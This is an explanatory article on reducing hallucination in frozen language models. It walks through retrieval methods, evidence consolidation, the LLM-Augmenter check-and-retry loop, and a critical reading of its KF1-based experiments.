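# Reducing hallucination in a fixed language model with retrieved evidence and automated feedback

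## Hallucination, and what can be changed when the model is fixed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one and repeats. What it retains from training is stored in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and it doesn't look anything up as it writes. The resulting text can be fluent but false, an error researchers call a hallucination.

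Someone who controls the weights can try to reduce these errors by training the model further. Everyone else has to work outside the model, for example with a program that searches for evidence, adds it to the prompt (the text the model receives), checks the draft answer, and asks for a new one if the check fails. LLM-Augmenter, which Microsoft researchers described in 2023, does all of this without changing the model's weights.

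### Why the falsehoods are fluent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested an answer only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Sentences that give a birthday are common in training text, so the model had ample material from which to learn their form, but little or nothing from which to learn Kalai's date.

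In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, made the point exact. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now use the language model as a classifier: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it training text (which the theorem assumes to be free of errors) and half random errors. Then

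error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (classifier's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two is easiest to see for an error that the classifier wrongly accepts. Such an error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The term δ is the gap between the probability the model places above the threshold and the share of training text that lies there. Ordinary next-word training pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since every right date has 364 wrong ones. That leaves the misclassification rate, and no classifier can tell right dates from wrong ones for people it has no data on.

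For facts that follow no pattern, a companion theorem puts the error rate at or above roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to recur, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network is a worse store for titles than a database.

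None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed table and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, and later stages of training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate because most tests give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

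The memory is also dated. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, learned from text up to November 2020. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, gave it questions tied to particular dates. It answered 26.3% of the whole set correctly and 15.8% of the 80 questions about 2021 and after. (That it got any of those right is presumably because some answers do not change from one year to the next, or are easy to guess.)

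In their survey *Augmented Language Models*, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) traced such failures to the need for a single set of weights to hold everything that the limited prompt does not supply. If they are right, supplying more in the prompt should help, but it is only a partial remedy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a scoring rule that rewards guessing still does so when a search finds nothing, and that a search may not help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

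### Grounded and factual are different properties

Researchers have come to use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that before calling an output a hallucination, researchers must state what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

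A statement is grounded if the evidence given to the model supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. "Hallucination" here means a fluent statement that is neither grounded nor factual, though many studies use a narrower definition.

An answer can be fully grounded in its source and still be false. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described how easily this happens in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain had published a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, Futurism reported, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots that repeated it had accurately reported what the page said, so their answers would have passed a check against it.

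Models also differ in whether they are good at groundedness or factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 15 models on groundedness, using long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, and on factuality, using questions they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on groundedness and 57.1% on factuality, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%. The two tests use different questions, so the gap within one model means little, but it would be hard to explain why these two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests if groundedness and factuality were one skill.

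### Why leave the weights alone

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. A frozen model is one that the system builder uses without changing its weights. Builders often have to use a frozen model. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, noted that many of the best models were available only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns output but allows neither fine-tuning nor access to the internals. Even when the weights were public, fine-tuning could be too expensive. Fine-tuning BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, took 72 processors at $15,000 each, over a million dollars of hardware.

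Other builders could fine-tune but prefer not to. Prices, case law and patients' records change, and replacing a document in a search index is far easier than retraining a model. An index also lets an organisation delete a private record or decide who may see it, which is hard once a model has been trained on the record. Whoever runs the model still receives the passages that go into a prompt. Fine-tuning on new facts also does not reliably cure hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that it can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

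### What a surrounding program can change

Lazaridou and colleagues used each question, word for word, as a Google search query. For simple questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the right answer appeared in the top 50 paragraphs 85% of the time. For HotpotQA, whose questions join several facts, it appeared 55.5% of the time. One HotpotQA question asks how the mother of Yeshahework Yilma was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A program could do better by first searching for the mother's name and then using that name in a second search.

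The **retriever** searches a collection or the web and returns passages. Keyword retrievers score a passage by the query words in it and give rare words more weight. The standard formula, BM25, also makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, and corrects for the length of the passage. Suppose an employee searches a staff handbook of 1,000 equally long passages for "sabbatical pay". BM25 gives a word that occurs in n of N passages the weight ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). If "sabbatical" occurs in 4 passages and "pay" in 300, their weights are 5.4 and 1.2. A passage about sending sabbatical forms to the pay office contains each word once and scores 6.6. A passage with "pay" three times scores 1.9, because at a common setting three occurrences count as about 1.6. The passage the employee needs, "Staff on long leave keep half their salary", scores zero because it shares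 no word with the query.

A dense retriever can find that passage. It uses a neural network called an encoder to turn every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The program computes these vectors in advance, encodes the query the same way, and ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but with only two, the query might be (0.8, 0.6), the long-leave sentence (0.6, 0.8) and a sentence about pay day (0, 1). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for long leave and 0.60 for pay day. Keyword matching tends to be safer for part numbers and unusual surnames, and many systems run both. Neither method measures whether a passage is true, so "Staff on long leave keep their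 full salary" would get nearly the same score as the long-leave sentence.

The order of a prompt's parts and the amount of evidence in it both matter. Lazaridou and colleagues split web pages into six-sentence paragraphs, ranked these by a keyword method related to BM25, and gave Gopher one paragraph at a time, after 15 solved examples that each consisted of evidence, question and answer. Results were lower on every dataset when they put the question before the evidence.

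**The verifier and the number of attempts.** A verifier is any automatic check that accepts or rejects a draft, such as another language model or a rule that counts shared words. The model usually makes several attempts so that the verifier can choose among them. Lazaridou and colleagues had Gopher produce four answers for each of 50 paragraphs and kept the one with the best score. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference was as follows.

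| What Gopher received | One answer | Best-scoring of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 21.7% | 25.8% |
| Google results, scored by the probability of the answer | 23.1% | 32.7% |
| Google results, scored by several probabilities combined | – | 38.4% |
| The correct passage from the dataset | – | 61.7% |

Using search results but generating only one answer added 1.4 points. Most of the improvement came from generating many candidates and choosing well among them. The scoring method also mattered, because when the researchers ranked answers only by the probability the model assigned them, adding paragraphs eventually made results worse. They suspected that the model was assigning high probability to wrong answers that appeared in the evidence. Even with the correct passage in the prompt, Gopher missed more than a third of the questions, although exact matching marks some good answers wrong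 because of their wording.

A verifier can also work without evidence by allowing abstention, which means returning no answer or saying that the answer is not known. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, and wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, based on the scores they report. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

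### From trained retrieval to prompting

Retrieval at first required training the model that used it. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and trained the retriever and the text generator together. According to Lazaridou and colleagues, the systems of that period needed training before they would stay faithful to the passages they received.

The 2022 experiments with Gopher removed that requirement by using a few solved examples in the prompt to get an unchanged model to use search results. On the questions about 2021 and later, its score rose from 15.8% to 22.4%. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model with search results outscored the 280-billion-parameter model without them. The method helped less on questions that require reasoning, where the smaller models stayed near chance with or without evidence. Even the large model remained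 weaker on recent events than on the full set, which Lazaridou and colleagues attributed to conflict between the new evidence and older information in the weights.

REPLUG, in 2023, kept the language model frozen and trained only the retriever. To answer a question, the system retrieves the ten nearest passages, runs the model once with each passage placed before the question, and averages the ten sets of next-word probabilities, giving closer passages more weight. To train the retriever, Shi and colleagues took a text whose continuation they knew, retrieved 20 passages, and recorded the probability the frozen model gave to the true continuation with each passage in front. They then adjusted the retriever to rank passages more nearly in order of how much they helped the model predict that continuation.

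An off-the-shelf retriever raised the Natural Questions score of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 40.6% to 44.7%, and the trained retriever raised it to 45.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, the score rose from 68.3% to 71.4% and 71.8%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from having relevant passages, and training the retriever added less than a point on each test. The passages did have to be relevant, since random ones made a smaller GPT-3 model's predictions worse in a separate test. In the one example that Shi and colleagues analyze, retrieval mainly helped the model predict a rare name, that of the poet Li Bai, as the theory of facts seen only once would suggest. The paper describes its frozen models as "black box", but REPLUG needs the model's probabilities, which an interface that returns only text does not provide.

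This work used a kind of model that is now outdated. Gopher had not been trained to use search results, so solved examples in the prompt had to show it how. By early 2023, Mialon and colleagues could already list systems that had learned to use tools from demonstrations or rewards, and as of 2026 the developers of the leading assistants train them to search and to answer from what they find. "Frozen" therefore now means only that the system builder leaves the model unchanged, and the model may already have learned to use evidence. Gopher and Codex lacked that training, so there is little reason to expect a five-point gain over either of them to recur when an identical program is built around an assistant that already searches.

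## How LLM-Augmenter works

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) combines retrieval, checking and retrying in one loop around a frozen model, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers tested it on three tasks: talking about news stories, answering travellers' questions from customer reviews and FAQs, and answering questions that require several Wikipedia tables and passages. The loop is the same in all three, but the retriever and the check differ, and the experiments used only some of the parts in the design.

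### The loop

In one of the travel dialogues, the user turns down a restaurant called Golden Wok, and the assistant suggests The Nirala, which serves Indian food. The user then asks whether the beer there is good value. ChatGPT on its own replies that it has no information on beer prices and recommends contacting the restaurant.

LLM-Augmenter first searches the reviews and FAQs and puts five snippets in the prompt. In these snippets, one reviewer says the drinks are well priced and another complains about the prices. Even so, ChatGPT's draft is another apology for having no information. The program scores this draft against the snippets and, because the score is too low, prompts ChatGPT for a new draft. The next draft says that reviewers disagree about the prices, and the program sends it to the user.

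Between these steps, a module called Working Memory stores the state of the conversation, which Peng and colleagues write as (q, e, o, u, f, h_q).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example, after the apology |
|---|---|---|
| q | The user's current query | Whether the beer is good value |
| e | Evidence | Five snippets from reviews and FAQs |
| o | Candidate answers | The apology |
| u | Utility score | A number below the threshold |
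| f | Feedback | A request to try again |
| h_q | The dialogue before the query | The exchange about the two restaurants |

In any state, the program can fetch evidence, ask the language model for a draft, or send the user a draft that has passed the check. A module called Policy picks one of these three actions, and another module, the Action Executor, carries it out.

Peng and colleagues describe all this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that requires one decision after another. At each step the program is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The new state may depend on chance, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant from earlier steps. Formally, the process is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set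 of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This description matters if the builder wants to train the policy by trial and error. With hand-written rules, which Peng and colleagues used for their main results, the system reduces to a short program:

```
e = consolidate(search(q, h))
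f = none
repeat:
    o = LLM(prompt(q, h, e, f))
    u = utility(o, e)
    if u >= threshold:
        send o to the user and stop
    f = feedback(q, e, o, h)
```

As described, the loop runs until a draft passes. A working implementation also needs a limit on the number of attempts and a rule for when every draft fails, such as sending the best-scoring one or abstaining. Each retry calls a slow and expensive model again, and Peng and colleagues report that ChatGPT often needed two calls per answer. They suggest showing the user the first draft immediately, then notifying them if a more accurate answer becomes available.

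### Finding and connecting the evidence

The Knowledge Consolidator module gathers evidence. For the news and travel tasks, it was little more than a keyword search that returned five snippets. A snippet can lose its meaning without the surrounding text. One of the five snippets about The Nirala reads "I found them to be overpriced and mediocre", where "them" could be the drinks or the dishes. ChatGPT's second draft treated the snippet as a comment on drink prices.

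The Wikipedia task needed more than a search because an answer can depend on several pages. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which player joined the football club Los Angeles Galaxy in 2013 from a team with 12 international titles. Wikipedia's table of the club's signings that season lists eight players and their former teams, but not the teams' titles. The titles are on the former teams' own pages, which have little in common with a question about Los Angeles. A retriever that compares each text separately with the question may well find the table but miss the page that completes the answer.

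Evidence consolidation means linking, filtering and ordering retrieved passages before they go into the prompt. LLM-Augmenter borrows its consolidation method from CORE, a question-answering system that Ma, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Open-domain Question Answering via Chain of Reasoning over Heterogeneous Knowledge* (2022). Hao Cheng and Jianfeng Gao worked on both systems.

CORE starts with a dense retriever, which fetches 100 tables for a question of this type. It ranks them by the inner product of the question's vector and each table's vector, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths.

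**The linker** then connects names in those tables to Wikipedia passages. It uses BERT, a small language model that turns each word or word fragment in a text into a vector that also reflects the words around it. One copy of BERT reads the table row by row and marks which words belong to a name. Another copy supplies the vectors for the name's first and last words, h_i and h_j, and the linker averages them:

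e = (h_i + h_j) / 2

Here e stands for an entity, not the evidence in Working Memory. A third copy has already turned every passage into a vector, and the linker picks the passage whose vector has the largest inner product with e.

Matching only the cell's text would often fail. In Ma and colleagues' example of a table about a college volleyball tournament, the cell "VCU" refers to the VCU Rams, not Virginia Commonwealth University. In the Galaxy table, "São Paulo" has to lead to the football club, not the city. They trained the linker on about 8,000 tables, using Wikipedia's own hyperlinks as correct matches and wrong passages that a keyword search had ranked highly as incorrect ones. On 789 further tables, the linker found 63.0% of the hyperlinks, and 60.3% of the links it proposed were correct. Errors are therefore common, but the next step has to discard many links anyway.

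Those 789 tables link to about 20,000 different passages, or 25 per table, so a hundred retrieved tables can easily bring in a thousand passages. The linker also doesn't use the question, so its links are the same whether the user asks about titles or stadiums.

**The chainer** uses the question to select among them. It relies on T0-3B, an openly released language model with 3 billion weights, in an unusual way. It gives T0 a table or a passage, followed by an instruction to write a question based on it, and measures how much probability T0 assigns to the question that the user actually asked. A passage that makes the question more probable is more likely to be relevant to it. For a table t and a linked passage p, the score is

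score(t, p) = S_R(t, q) + α S(q|t) + β S(q|p)

S(q|t) and S(q|p) are the average log-probabilities of the words in the question, given the table and given the passage. S_R is the log of the table's share of the retriever's scores, after each score has been exponentiated. (Ma and colleagues print S_R with a minus sign, which would favour less relevant tables if the other terms are log-probabilities, as they describe them.)

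The formula simplifies Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a chain given the question is proportional to P(q|t, p) × P(p|t) × P(t|q). Ma and colleagues dropped the middle factor because the linker's scores carried little information about which chain was relevant. They also split the first factor into separate parts for the table and the passage, so that T0 scores each text once instead of scoring every combination.

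Suppose one candidate joins the Galaxy table to the page on São Paulo, and the other joins it to the page on C.S.D. Municipal, a Guatemalan club that another of the eight signings came from. Both use the same table, so their scores can differ only in the last term. Ma and colleagues set β to 9 for this dataset. If the average log-probability of the question is −2.0 given the São Paulo page and −2.6 given the other, the São Paulo chain scores 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points higher. The program then attaches the table's header and the relevant row to the passage, so that the finished chain contains both the transfer and the description of the club. LLM-Augmenter passed the five best pieces of evidence to ChatGPT.

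In tests by Ma and colleagues, CORE's linker and chainer improved retrieval on OTT-QA, the dataset that Peng and colleagues later used for their Wikipedia task. With the retriever alone, the answer appeared in the top 50 pieces of evidence for 37.6% of questions. Adding the linker and chainer raised this to 82.9%. Searching tables and passages together from the start, without links, reached only 42.6%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, the linker and chainer raised the figure from 87.0% to 88.1%.

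Joining the pieces also helped the model that read them. CORE's reader, which Ma and colleagues had trained on such chains, answered 49.0% of OTT-QA development questions exactly right. Its score fell to 38.7% when they turned off T0's ranking, and to 29.1% when they also gave it the tables and passages as separate texts. These two tests used more and shorter texts, but in a similar comparison that change alone lowered the score by only 0.3 points. ChatGPT had no such training, so these figures do not apply directly to LLM-Augmenter.

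### The prompt

A module called the Prompt Engine turns the contents of Working Memory into text. For the travel task, the prompt has three parts:

1. An instruction to act as a travel-planning chatbot and answer "nicely and accurately based on the knowledge snippets".
2. The snippets.
3. The dialogue so far, with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's, ending where the next answer should begin.

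The news prompt is the same except that it omits the reference to travel. When ChatGPT works alone, it receives no snippets and is instructed only to answer nicely. The two set-ups therefore differ in their instructions as well as their evidence.

The Wikipedia prompt describes a "highly intelligent question answering bot" that can answer from documents and tables. It instructs ChatGPT to reply "Unknown" to nonsense questions, trick questions, and questions with no clear answer. The evidence comes next, then the question.

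None of these templates marks a place for feedback, so anyone rebuilding the system has to choose where to put it. Peng and colleagues list the prompt's parts as the instruction, query, dialogue, evidence and feedback. They don't list the rejected draft, although feedback that "the response" is inconsistent makes little sense without it. The simplest arrangement is to add the rejected draft at the end of the dialogue, followed by the feedback.

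### The check

The Utility module scores each draft and produces feedback if the score is too low. The score can come from trained models that rate qualities such as fluency and factuality, from hand-written rules, or from a weighted combination of several scores. For the news and travel tasks, Peng and colleagues used one rule, which compares the draft's Knowledge F1 (KF1) with a threshold.

KF1 measures how many words an answer shares with the evidence. Let a be the number of words in the answer, k the number in the evidence, and m the number that match, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match, m/a, and recall is the share of the evidence's words that match, m/k. KF1 is their harmonic mean:

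KF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (a + k)

Suppose the evidence is "The restaurant is open on Sunday and serves Indian food" and the draft is "The restaurant is not open on Sunday and serves Indian food". All ten words of the evidence appear in the eleven-word draft, so precision is 10/11, recall is 10/10, and KF1 is 20/21, or about 0.95. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the draft contradicts the evidence about whether the restaurant is open on Sunday, which a customer is likely to care about.

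The draft "Yes, you can eat Indian there on a Sunday" is correct, but only "Indian", "on" and "Sunday" match, so its KF1 is 6/19, or about 0.32. With any threshold between 0.32 and 0.95, the system would accept the false answer and reject the true one.

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) used KF1 to evaluate chatbots on dialogues written by people, comparing each answer with the source the person had consulted. A program in operation has no such reference, so LLM-Augmenter compares the answer with whatever the retriever found. If the retriever returns the wrong passage, an answer that repeats it will score well.

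The length of the evidence also affects KF1. The five snippets about The Nirala contain 72 words. By a plain word count, the apology shares 10 of its 27 words with them and has a KF1 of 0.20, while the accepted answer shares 18 of 25 and has a KF1 of 0.37. A 25-word answer could have reached only 0.52 even if every word had matched. A threshold that suits five short snippets would therefore be too strict for five long ones. Peng and colleagues specify only "a certain threshold", so a builder would have to tune it on examples.

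The apology was a poor answer because the snippets covered the price of drinks. If they hadn't, the apology would have been correct but would have scored just as low. A check based on shared words tends to reject abstentions whether or not they are justified, and the retry then pushes the model toward an answer closer to the evidence.

For the Wikipedia task, Peng and colleagues scored drafts on recall alone, which measures how much of the evidence a draft covers and doesn't penalize length. A draft that copied all the evidence would get the highest possible score, even though the questions call for answers of a few words. A draft that said only "Unknown" would score zero unless the evidence contained that word.

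Peng and colleagues say their system reduces hallucination. Microsoft's later blog post, *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (2024), describes the same work mainly as improving groundedness. Groundedness is closer to what KF1 measures, but as the Sunday example shows, an answer can share nearly all its words with the evidence without being grounded in it.

### The feedback

When KF1 falls below the threshold, the program returns the same message for every query and every kind of error: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." The message doesn't identify the faulty part of the draft or the snippet that the model should have used. For the apology about beer it is also inaccurate, since the draft left out the evidence more than it contradicted it. ChatGPT still produced a better answer, perhaps because the message directed it back to the snippets, or perhaps only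 because it had another try.

Peng and colleagues also tried what they call self-criticism, in which the program prompts ChatGPT to evaluate its own draft and suggest improvements, then uses the reply as feedback. This requires an extra call to the model, and ChatGPT may overlook the errors it made in writing the draft. The suggestions are more detailed than the fixed message, and Peng and colleagues expect them to help more on complex tasks, but the two kinds of feedback scored about the same in their customer-service test.

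The Galaxy example shows the kind of feedback the full design is meant to produce. With the evidence in the prompt, ChatGPT's draft names Jaime Penedo, a goalkeeper who did join in 2013. The feedback is that Penedo came from C.S.D. Municipal, and that the evidence doesn't give the number of international titles that club has won. This identifies which half of the question the draft left unanswered. The program adds the feedback to the prompt and queries ChatGPT again. Juninho is the answer that satisfies both halves. He is a midfielder who came from São Paulo, a club with three Copa Libertadores wins and nine other international trophies.

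A count of shared words could not have produced this message, and might not have rejected the draft at all, since Penedo's name and former club are both in the table. In the design, such feedback comes from a text-generating model Q with weights ψ, which takes the query, evidence, draft and dialogue as input:

f = Q_ψ(q, e, o, h_q)

In the Wikipedia experiments, however, Peng and colleagues generated the feedback from a template, so the Galaxy example reflects what they had in mind better than what they tested.

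### The policy

With ChatGPT, Peng and colleagues used a hand-written policy that always fetches evidence, evaluates the draft and gives feedback for a revision. Always searching is simple but wasteful for messages such as greetings, which need no evidence. A builder can add rules, for example to search a product database whenever a query names a product. Peng and colleagues also tested asking ChatGPT whether it needs outside knowledge and searching only if it does.

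The alternative is to learn the policy. Peng and colleagues did this with T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to choose the next action, using a method called REINFORCE. The goal is to find weights θ for the policy π that give the highest average reward. In its basic form, the method tries an action a in state s, observes the reward R, and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(a|s)

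The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) gives the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more probable, and η sets the size of the step. If fetching evidence before answering leads to a reward of 0.4 and answering at once leads to 0.2, the method gives the update towards fetching twice the weight of the update towards answering at once. Over many trials, the policy comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards.

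Trials with real users are expensive, so Peng and colleagues propose training the policy in three stages. It first imitates hand-written rules, then practises with a language model that simulates a user, and finally learns from real users. Their experiment had no real users and used KF1 as the reward. Each trial was in effect a single exchange, so the reward needed no discount factor. A policy trained this way learns to increase word overlap, and it would earn almost the full reward for the false claim that the restaurant is closed on Sunday.

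### What they trained and what they left fixed

Peng and colleagues never changed ChatGPT's weights. The table shows which of the surrounding parts needed training.

| Part | News and travel tasks | Wikipedia task |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Keyword search, no training | Dense retriever, trained |
| Linker | None | Trained on about 8,000 tables |
| Chainer | None | T0-3B with its weights fixed; α and β tuned |
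| Check | KF1 and a threshold | Recall |
| Feedback | Fixed message; also ChatGPT's own critique in the travel task | Template |
| Policy | Hand-written rules; also a trained T5-Base in the travel task | Hand-written rules |

The chainer needed very little fitting. Ma and colleagues did not train T0. They tried every whole number from 1 to 20 for α and β, and kept the pair that most often left the answer among the selected chains. T0 is still slow to run, taking about five hours on one high-end processor to process a million pairs of questions and texts, or roughly 18 seconds for a question with a thousand candidates.

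The travel version is far easier to rebuild. With the hand-written policy, it needs a keyword index, a function that counts shared words, one fixed message and access to a chat model, and the builder doesn't have to train anything.

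## What the LLM-Augmenter experiments measured

Peng and colleagues ran their main experiments with the ChatGPT of early 2023, so the scores are out of date. Their design still matters because other systems of this kind can share its weakness. LLM-Augmenter asks for new drafts until one has a high enough KF1, which is also the main score Peng and colleagues used to judge performance on the conversation tasks.

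### News and travel conversations

For the news task, Peng and colleagues collected Reddit threads from 2021 and 2022 that linked to news articles. They picked a reference passage for each thread by its word overlap with the conversation and dropped threads with low overlap, which left 1,370 examples. For the travel task, which they call Customer Service, they used an existing collection of dialogues whose human-written replies drew on particular reviews and FAQs. The organisers had not yet released the test set, so Peng and colleagues used the validation set, which developers normally use for tuning.

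The experiments compared ChatGPT alone with four versions of the system. Two used retrieved evidence, one with feedback and one without. The other two used reference evidence instead of search results. For news, this was the passage picked by overlap, and for travel, it was the reviews and FAQs behind the human reply.

| Task and version | KF1 | BLEU | BLEURT | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
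| News: ChatGPT alone | 26.7 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 58.9 |
| News: retrieved evidence | 35.0 | 6.7 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| News: retrieved evidence and feedback | 36.4 | 7.6 | 27.7 | 54.2 |
| News: reference evidence | 57.4 | 19.2 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| News: reference evidence and feedback | 60.8 | 21.5 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Travel: ChatGPT alone | 31.3 | 4.7 | 48.0 | 28.8 |
| Travel: retrieved evidence | 34.1 | 4.8 | 47.2 | 32.7 |
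| Travel: retrieved evidence and feedback | 37.4 | 3.9 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Travel: reference evidence | 45.6 | 6.5 | 54.4 | 33.0 |
| Travel: reference evidence and feedback | 52.8 | 5.6 | 52.5 | 45.1 |

KF1 measures the word overlap between answer and evidence, given here as a percentage. Peng and colleagues always computed it against the reference evidence, even when ChatGPT had received something else. BLEU and BLEURT compare the answer with the human reply. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, and BLEURT is a trained model that predicts how similar people would find the two texts.

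ChatGPT alone scored 26.7 and 31.3 on KF1 without seeing any evidence. Almost any reply about a restaurant shares words such as "the", "is" and "restaurant" with a review of it, so a score of around 30 can mean that the evidence had no effect on the replies.

Retrieval alone raised KF1 by 8.3 points on the news task and 2.7 on the travel task. Feedback, a fixed message asking ChatGPT to try again, added another 1.4 and 3.3 points, so it raised the travel score more than retrieval did. Peng and colleagues credit retrieved evidence with gains of about 10 points on news and 6 on travel, but those are the gains of the full system, including feedback.

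Comparing reference evidence with retrieved evidence suggests how much the retriever limited the system. Without feedback, reference evidence raised KF1 over ChatGPT alone by 30.7 points on news and 14.3 on travel, while retrieved evidence produced about a quarter of that gain on news and a fifth on travel. For the news task, Peng and colleagues describe a retriever specialised in searching Wikipedia, where there may often have been nothing from the article under discussion.

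Part of this gap comes from the score itself, since a model given the reference evidence is graded against that same text. But on travel, BLEURT, which compares the response only with the human reply, also rose from 47.2 with retrieved evidence to 54.4 with reference evidence. Better evidence therefore seems to have improved the answers, not just increased their overlap with the evidence. The rise in BLEU on news, from 6.7 to 19.2, is harder to interpret. Reddit comments rarely match a machine's wording that closely, and the overlap filter may have favoured threads in which people quoted the article.

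### Feedback and longer answers

With retrieved evidence, the program checks drafts against the search results, so the score inside the loop differs slightly from the final grade. With reference evidence, both use the same text, and the gain from feedback was more than twice as large, at 3.3 points instead of 1.4 on news and 7.2 instead of 3.3 on travel. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, since returning to good evidence should help more than returning to poor evidence. But a program that rejects answers with low KF1 tends to raise the average KF1 whether or not the answers improve.

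Feedback also made the travel answers more than a third longer, which can raise KF1 by itself. Suppose the evidence has 60 words, and half the words of any answer match it. By the formula 2m/(a + k), a 33-word answer scores 33/93, or 35%, and a 45-word answer scores 45/105, or 43%. The longer answer scores about 7 points higher because of length alone, and that is twice what feedback added with retrieved evidence.

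The comparisons with human replies don't settle whether the longer answers were better. When the system already used retrieved evidence, adding feedback lowered BLEU from 4.8 to 3.9 and BLEURT from 47.2 to 44.7, both below ChatGPT alone. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which two other overlap scores, METEOR and ROUGE-1, agreed best with human judgment on this kind of dialogue. METEOR rose from 13.6 to 14.7, while ROUGE-1 fell from 24.5 to 24.2. These mixed results weakly support their claim that the system reduces hallucination "without sacrificing the fluency and informativeness" of the answers.

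The news results are more convincing. Feedback lengthened the answers here too, but they stayed shorter than the answers ChatGPT gave on its own, and BLEU, BLEURT, METEOR and ROUGE-1 all rose slightly.

### Questions about Wikipedia

The Wikipedia task avoids the circularity because Peng and colleagues graded the model's answers against the short answers in the dataset, OTT-QA. The precision and recall below therefore measure word overlap with the correct answer rather than with the evidence. OTT-QA has about 40,000 questions, which draw on 400,000 tables and 6 million passages. About 87% of the questions require at least two steps.

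| What ChatGPT received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Raw search results | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Consolidated evidence | 7.1 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| Consolidated evidence and feedback | 8.9 | 33.9 | 11.8 |

ChatGPT alone almost never produced the right answer. It abstained on 17% of questions. Peng and colleagues read its errors and found that most were invented answers. The consolidation step, which links tables to passages, more than tripled F1 over raw search results. This is the paper's best evidence for any single component, because both versions passed five pieces of evidence to the same model and the consolidation step had no access to the grading score.

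Feedback raised F1 by a further 3.7 points. Recall more than doubled, while precision rose by less than two points, but that small rise matters because F1 depends heavily on the lower of the two figures. For any one answer, precision divided by recall equals the length of the correct answer divided by the length of the model's answer. Dividing average precision by average recall gives a rough estimate of this ratio for the answers that matched at least in part. The estimate falls from 0.48 without feedback to 0.26 with it, so those answers grew from about twice the length of the correct answer to about four times. Longer answers are to be expected from a check that rewards drafts for covering more of the evidence. The extra words were not all padding, since precision also rose.

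The five pieces of evidence contained the correct answer for only 50.8% of questions, so the retriever limited this task too. LLM-Augmenter took its consolidation method from a fine-tuned system that scored far higher. Ma and colleagues report that their trained reader reached an F1 of 55.7 on the development questions with 50 pieces of evidence and 47.0 with ten.

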